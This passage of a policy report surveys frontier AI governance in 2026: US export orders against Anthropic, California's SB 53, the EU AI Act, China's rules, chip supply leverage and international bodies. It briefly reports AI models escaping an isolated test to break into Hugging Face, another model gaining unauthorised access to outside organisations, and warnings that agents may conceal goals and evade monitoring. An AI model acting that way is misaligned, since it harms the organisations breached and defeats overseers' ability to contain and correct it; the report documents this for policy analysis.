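- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the bureau tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

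The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind, mostly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no earlier letter that covered every foreign national in the world.

The order had two legal weaknesses. First, it relied on a provision about military intelligence in named countries, but the ban also covered people such as Canadian accountants. Second, using a model over the internet may not be an export. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power to control remote access.

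Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government might have replied that access might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign company could distil the model. But under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States an ordinary finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also laborious and imperfect, so it is hard to see why the possibility of it should make access an export.

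No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try this again, and the next company would have to decide within hours whether to obey.

Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. They could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Oddly, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first.

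*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. He kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter refuses harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers a large amount of compute and earlier access to new models.

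The order also influenced OpenAI, which had not received one itself. In the same month, the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The 2 June scheme was voluntary, but developers had just seen what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country without a frontier developer has access to the best models only as a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw within days, even from an ally. This is true of closed models, but the United States could not have withdrawn access to published weights in this way. Even the Biden administration's control on model weights, which the November 2026 rule formally removed, did not apply to published weights.

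### What California can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which gives the state more power over frontier developers than almost any country has. California has used this power through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

The Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must

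- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments, when they release it;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

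The Act requires developers to disclose what they do, but it does not let California stop a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026.

California's compute threshold may also miss capable models. Grok 4's training compute was about five times the threshold, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below it, and Kimi K2.5 used only about a seventeenth of it. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes to the legislature.

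California can also sue AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped the environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

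The lawsuit concerns an incident during a company's internal testing. Government review before release, the main subject of the June executive order, would not necessarily have prevented it. If California wins, developers across the United States will have a strong financial reason to contain their experiments, whether or not Congress acts.

Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

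| Proposal | Main feature | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

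Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current rate of progress, the first models it applied to would be far more capable than those its drafters had in mind.

### China's rules for its developers

China's AI rules mainly cover services offered to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The service must conform to "core socialist values" and not produce content that threatens the state. Regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

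China's measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A very large model that a company uses only for its own research would therefore be exempt, though California's SB 53 would cover it. That model might be more dangerous than a small chatbot with many users, which is subject to the Chinese measures but not to SB 53.

China's government has encouraged developers to publish their models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called in its "AI Plus" plan for more support for open-source AI. Open releases suit a country with few chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Open releases also get foreign companies and researchers used to Chinese technology.

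Releasing model weights also gives up a good deal of control, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Rules for services inside China have little effect on how people abroad use a downloaded model.

China could probably add the weights of powerful models to its list of restricted technology exports, which has included some AI techniques since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski warn countries that relying on open models exposes them to more political risk than most people assume.

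### Could developers move to escape the rules?

Scherer worried in 2016 that even large firms might move their AI work abroad if rules at home became too intrusive. Moving a head office from California to Texas would do little to help a company avoid SB 53, because the law defines a developer by the models it has trained, wherever its headquarters are. Few companies would give up their Californian customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

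An American frontier developer would find it much harder to leave the country. Most of the chips it uses are in the United States and belong to American companies. A new site abroad would need American-controlled chips and, in many countries, a licence for them. The company would also have to persuade its researchers to move, and might need permission to share controlled technology with new foreign staff.

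An American company can build its next data centre abroad more easily than it can move itself abroad. Slow permits could be reason enough to build elsewhere, since a year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth place in the Carnegie Endowment's model. The company would then avoid American rules on land and power, but its models would still be subject to American law.

Chinese developers have moved some of their work abroad by renting chips in Southeast Asia and Japan. The United States responded with a rule that depends on where the customer is headquartered rather than where the chips are. A Chinese company might then move its headquarters too. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within days, China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese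 export controls and other laws.

A small company whose main assets are people and software can move to another country, though its former government may object. A frontier developer is harder to move because it depends on its chips, and the United States and China, which host these developers, both have ways to keep them from leaving.

### The power to govern and the will to do so

The United States has often not used its power. It announced in 2025 that it would not enforce its worldwide chip rule, and sales to data centres used by Chinese companies continued until it wrote another rule. Its officials have also disagreed about the purpose of the controls. AsiaOne reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but the Commerce Department had not.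 Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department administers export controls. BIS (2026) stressed this in its announcement. When reporters asked about the dispute, Trump described one side as wanting to be friendly with China and the other as wanting "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. A cloud company deciding whether to turn away Chinese customers cannot know which view will prevail next year.

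Trump has also used technology restrictions as a bargaining tool before meetings with Chinese leaders. The November rule took effect on the day he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. If the United States is willing to trade the controls away, they are a poor foundation for long-term safety rules.

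A government's willingness to cut off foreign users also does not imply that it will regulate developers at home. The June directive was the most forceful action any government had taken against a frontier model, but it rested on a secret letter to one company and set no standard that other developers could follow. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Members of Congress told Lutnick in a letter of 18 June that the action raised important questions for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

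China has shown a more consistent will to act than the United States, but mainly to control what AI tells the Chinese public and to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. It could bar companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek from publishing a model's weights until the model passes a test for dangerous capabilities, and it could enforce this without American help. But China's leaders have a reason not to impose such a rule as long as they see open models as a source of influence abroad.

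## How much can other countries govern?

Governments outside the United States and China have to deal with frontier models that foreign companies built. Here, a middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence through its market, industry or rules. It can set conditions on what foreign developers sell to its citizens, and may also be able to set them on chips and machines its own companies export or on data centres within its territory. It can also try to depend less on others through sovereign AI, which a state can build, run or keep using without another state's permission.

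### What twenty middle powers have enacted

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and territories and the European Union as of 30 July 2026. It examines whether they have rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It excludes defence and national security, where many rules are secret.

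The team chose the twenty countries for regional spread and for the languages its members could read, then checked that they covered a wide range of economic weight, computing infrastructure and diplomatic influence. The sample runs from France, which scored highest, to Kenya. It is not random, so its percentages do not generalize to other countries. EU law binds both France and Germany, so they are not fully independent cases.

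A jurisdiction qualified only if no company based there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to published estimates. France and Canada qualified because Mistral AI and Cohere fall below that threshold. California uses the same threshold, which is only a rough guide to which companies are at the frontier.

The search found 101 instruments with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. According to the study's abstract, only the EU has such a duty, but the findings list both. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier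 developer.

Governments have been quicker to set up expert bodies than to give them powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

Guidance with little legal force can still influence what companies do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. But this pressure works on banks and government suppliers, which seldom train frontier models.

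Schwab and colleagues argue that a middle power cannot regulate at the point where a model's capabilities are set, so it has to work through deployers, public buyers, platforms and supervised firms. They are right about direct control, since no European official can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or halt a training run in Texas. But a government can bar a product from sale unless its maker took certain steps while building it, as governments have long done with cars and medicines. How well that works depends on how much the maker wants to sell there.

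### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. All such developers have duties on documentation, copyright and information for companies that build on their models, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, summarise. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also

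- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. South Korea set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model must also meet two other conditions, which concern how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be.

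| Model | Training compute (FLOP, Epoch AI estimates) | Above the EU line, 10²⁵? | Above the South Korean line, 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 is much more capable than GPT-4, so the Commission will probably need its power to designate models more and more often.

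These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. But OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute about every nine days in 2026.

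A recall would work well against a closed model, because the developer can block European customers within hours, but not against weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

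Two incidents that summer gave the office a hard first case. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent both companies questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, says the office did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

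In November the Commission asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

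Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test. The exemption would be harder to invoke for any of the models that were already on sale in Europe. The Commission has sounded confident, and in September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

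If the narrow reading is right, the Act has a serious gap. A company could use its most capable model internally for months, with all the risks of doing so, before most of the Act's duties applied. California's SB 53 does cover internal use.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a European policy group, that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisors by 2030. OpenAI listed three times that many contributors to GPT-5 alone. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They said the EU should be able to verify figures such as the compute used in training.

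### Do companies comply or stay away?

The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, though the Act still applies to Meta. Developers have appointed European representatives and answered the AI Office's questions. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. That is fairly good evidence that the reporting duty affects American companies, even if OpenAI would have had to tell the public something anyway.

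Companies have sometimes kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta did not license its Llama models that handle images to companies based in the EU, and Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until 2025. Meta complained of unpredictable regulation and Apple of competition law, so neither case is much evidence of how companies respond to the AI Act's safety duties. But a single mid-sized country has also obtained modest changes to a service. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there in 2023, and OpenAI returned within about a month after making changes that included better privacy notices and age checks.

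Suppose the developer with $40 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving would give up $8 billion a year, nearly seven times the maximum fine, so the fine alone would hardly drive the company out. But the threat to leave is more credible when chips are scarce, because a developer that stops serving Europeans can use the same chips to serve someone else. It is also more credible because the developer need not leave completely. It can hold back its newest model for a few months and go on selling the older ones, which costs far less and leaves European customers behind their competitors.

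### Can chip suppliers set conditions?

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply things that American AI companies cannot easily replace. In theory, the Dutch government could license sales of ASML's machines only to factories whose customers accept safety rules. None of the four is known to have used its position to influence how a buyer develops AI, and most of their export controls on advanced chip technology have followed American policy.

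The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China in 2019, after American pressure. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, after further American lobbying. In 2024 the Dutch took over export licensing for two older ASML models from the United States, but the policy changed little. South Korean memory makers need American permission to send US equipment to their own factories in China.

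Suppliers that have restricted exports on their own have done so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korean companies found other sources and made more of the materials themselves, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, but suspended them after two days. Such restrictions give customers a reason to find another supplier, though EUV machines would be much harder to replace than chemicals.

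A condition on how developers behave would be even harder to enforce. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer. The Dutch government would have to require each company to impose the condition on the next. Blocking sales of new machines would also take a year or more to affect the supply of chips, and it would affect careful and careless developers alike.

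The supplier states also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop production of the machines too. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. Supplier states probably have enough leverage to bargain for something the US government can easily grant, such as reliable access to American models, but not to impose safety rules that it opposes.

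A supplier state's power also depends on whether it hosts a company's headquarters or its factories. Liu and Turobov count Switzerland as mainly a host of headquarters and Vietnam as mainly a host of production. The Swiss government can give orders to managers, but most of the equipment is abroad. Vietnam can close a factory, but it cannot easily tell the foreign owner whom to supply.

Two governments each held one of these in the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, and the one with the factory had more leverage. Nexperia has its headquarters in the Netherlands and a Chinese owner, and finishes most of its chips in China. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block the company's decisions. Within days, China stopped exports from the Chinese factory. Carmakers around the world began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

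Many governments may not know where they hold strong positions. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that none mentioned a third of the 137 supply chain elements on their list. Four elements, including public subsidies and datasets, accounted for about a third of all references.

### What a host state gains

A country that hosts a foreign-owned data centre gets tax revenue, some jobs and some of the construction spending. It gets less construction spending than the headline figures suggest. If computing equipment makes up 70–80% of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site, only about $8–11 billion is left for everything else.

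The host country also gains legal power over the site and can shut it down as a last resort. It could require every data centre on its territory to report large training runs, without needing US permission. Companies could respond by running those jobs elsewhere. Even if all countries outside the United States and China acted together, developers would still have the 72% of the world's compute that is in the United States.

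Economists who study mines and oilfields describe an "obsolescing bargain", in which an investor has the stronger bargaining position until it has spent its money, after which the host government can raise taxes or change the terms. Data centres differ because their most valuable part, the chips, loses value quickly. If chips last five years, the owner has to replace a fifth of them each year to keep the same capacity, and the United States can refuse to license the replacements. A Gulf state that seized an American data centre would have chips that were useful for a few years, but it would probably get no more.

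The owner's government therefore keeps considerable control. It can tell the company to refuse certain customers, as the US rule of November 2026 in effect does in Southeast Asia. It can also set conditions before any chips arrive. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems around the time of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. The owner's government can also get access to the data. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data stored in Europe.

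Hosting adds less regulatory power for a European country than for a Gulf one, because the EU's AI Act already gives it rights over the models themselves, wherever the chips are. Hosting matters more for reliability, since a site in Europe is under European courts and less exposed to war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm their rivals. Iran's threat against OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi was an early example. The host country bears part of that risk for a foreign company and government.

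### How far can sovereign AI go?

The case for self-reliance became much stronger in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They are mainly concerned about cyber defence. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by March 2026 the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per full attempt. A country whose defenders lack such models is at a serious disadvantage against attackers who have them.

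Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most states can train frontier models. Training costs grow two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year, so a state that matched the leaders once would need four to twelve times as much money to do so again two years later. They cite the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, which puts the share of relevant computing power controlled by the United States and China at about 90%. That is higher than the 82% in Epoch AI's customs data, perhaps because the two sources measure different things. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that states instead combine several partial protections, train people and improve basic security.

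| Protection | What it guards against | What the state still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to closed models | A sudden cut-off like that of June 2026 | A foreign government keeping its promise |
| Running models on local chips | A foreign data centre refusing service | Imported chips, and replacements for them |
| Open weights | The loss of any one supplier | Foreign developers, for newer models |
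| Capacity pooled with other states | Having to use other countries' models | Imported chips, partners and experienced staff |

**Guaranteed access** is the only one of the four that provides the best models. The guarantee has to come from the US government, because no American company can promise to disobey its orders. Lutnick's June exemption for selected organisations suggests one form the guarantee could take, but he could change that list at any time. A promise would be more reliable if breaking it harmed the United States, so the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have an advantage over countries that supply nothing comparable.

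**Running models locally** means that a country cut off from new chips would lose AI capability gradually rather than suddenly, since the chips it already has would keep working. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, for example, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. At 40% of their maximum speed, these would take about six and a half years to repeat Grok 4's training but about four weeks to repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5. The machine's memory could hold the weights of about 300 copies of Kimi K3. That would be very useful to government analysts and security teams, but not enough to serve Japan's 120 million people.

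**Open weights** make it worthwhile to run models locally, and more than half of the Sovereign AI Index projects that disclose their methods have used them. A project that uses them can give a country control over how a model behaves, which languages it handles well and where the data goes, but not a better underlying model.

Governments that pooled their computing power could in principle train a model not far behind the frontier, but they have been slow to build shared capacity. The EU has not started building its AI gigafactories, and each partner in such a project will want sites and contracts in its own country.

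It makes sense for a rich or middle-sized state to rely mainly on local chips and open weights, with guaranteed access to the very best model for tasks that need it. Paying for this out of the ordinary security budget would be a mistake. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A country can fix these without anyone's permission, and doing so protects it against attackers using any model.

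### Do middle-power rules shape frontier development?

People who think EU rules affect models everywhere usually have the EU's data protection law in mind. Companies rebuilt their systems to comply with it and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether AI rules will spread the same way. Christoph argues that they won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that developers who sign the Code will follow it worldwide because making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

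Each is right about some of the duties. A developer can easily limit a report or a copyright notice to Europe. It can also run a stricter filter for European users, because filters are separate from the model. But it cannot protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, and if it tests a model for dangerous abilities before a European launch, it will have the results wherever else it releases the model. It could still release the model elsewhere before finishing those tests, so the EU may affect what developers learn about their models more than when they release them.

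Anton Leicht, a policy analyst whose essays Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that middle powers' use of regulation to constrain frontier development never had much effect and is now counterproductive. He argues that the AI Act has faltered because of delays, and that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile. Governments could once regulate foreign technology companies because few people paid attention, but in his view AI is now too prominent for that. Countries without a frontier developer suffer disruption from AI and get few of the gains, so he thinks they would do better to work on how AI is deployed.

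The delays are a weak part of this argument. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and later, but its rules for general-purpose models are separate. The AI Office gained its powers over developers of those models on schedule and used them within a month.

Leicht's point about politics is much stronger. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. The EU has about 5% of the world's AI compute and depends on American chips for nearly all of it. If enforcing the AI Act led to a chip embargo, the EU would lose far more than it could gain from a better risk assessment. The threat alone may make officials hesitate to impose a large fine or order a recall. That would explain why the Commission has so far only asked questions, though four months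 is also a short time for a regulator.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers already regulate deployment, as Leicht recommends. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Rules on use can prevent harm in banks, courts and elections, but they usually take effect after a dangerous capability exists, and someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital will not follow them.

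Rules for developers can also be useful without slowing them down. A government with a legal right to question developers can learn about incidents from them that it would otherwise read about in the press. Smaller countries can benefit from this right even if they don't hold it themselves. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a state without such powers keep its own record of serious incidents and pass it to the AI Office, which can question the developer.

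If the Commission takes formal action over the summer's incidents, its choice of remedy will show how far European rules reach. OpenAI could satisfy a demand for fuller reports by sending the Commission a document, without changing its practices in the United States. Complying with an order to isolate its tests properly would change those practices, because the company cannot secure its laboratories for Europe alone.

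## What can international bodies do when two countries hold most of the chips?

International bodies can study frontier AI, run joint tests, and publish companies' reports on their own safety work. One treaty would also set duties for governments, but it is not yet in force. None of these bodies can inspect a training run, and no AI treaty has the signatures of both the United States and China, which together host 82% of the world's AI compute.

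| Body | Members | United States | China | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Voted against it | Supports it | Has published a preliminary report and one brief |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Objects to it | Takes part | Has met once, in July |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders, including the EU | Founder | Not a founder | Does joint tests, has no legal powers |
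| OECD and G7 reporting scheme | Companies that volunteer | Leading developers report | No large developer in the first round | Publishes companies' own answers |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Not in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 countries | Not a member | Founder and host | New, with leadership unsettled in August |

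### Bodies that assess evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative asked the panel to focus on helping countries build their own capacity.

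The UN's AI panel reviews existing research on non-military AI and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. It is designed to work faster than the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six or seven years and whose summaries need governments' approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

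The panel has been quick so far. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, which said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late (summarized in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September it published a brief on the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people stopped this incident, but that is no assurance that they can keep control of more capable agents. The panel blamed neglected cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

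Such briefs get less scientific review than the annual reports. The panel must also rely on what others disclose because, unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot demand records from OpenAI.

At the Global Dialogue, governments discuss the panel's findings and AI policy more broadly. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance (张, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). China and the United States have taken opposing positions on global governance, each of which suits the country's own AI exports. China's ambassador argued at the session that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that countries should be free to choose AI products without being made to take sides (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). Less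 than two weeks before the session, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had rejected a global framework and urged countries to rely on partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

### Joint tests and voluntary reports

The network of national AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and test the same models together so that their results are comparable across countries. China was not a founding member of the network, but it set up a counterpart institute in 2025.

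The institutes usually need a developer's consent to test a closed model, but anyone can test an open one, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Foreign governments can therefore examine the best Chinese models more freely than the best American ones. Either way, they see a finished model and learn little about how the developer trained it or how the model behaved in internal tests.

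The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting scheme based on a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The reports make companies easier to compare, but a company can leave out problems it wants to hide.

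### The Council of Europe convention

Of these efforts, only the convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature is designed to bind governments on how they handle AI's risks. Parties must have measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban certain uses. They must apply the convention to their own public authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act.

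Most frontier training would fall outside the convention. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An ordinary training run would not meet that condition, though a test that breaks into another company's computers might well do so. Parties report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

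The convention will take effect a little over three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it in May 2026. On 23 October, the EU was still the only party to have done so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

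### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026)). Eight more soon joined. Iran and Vietnam were among those that signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

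WAICO's priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. None of these involves inspecting developers. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, cites an estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population and territory. Most have little AI capability, and SESEC leaves open whether they will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

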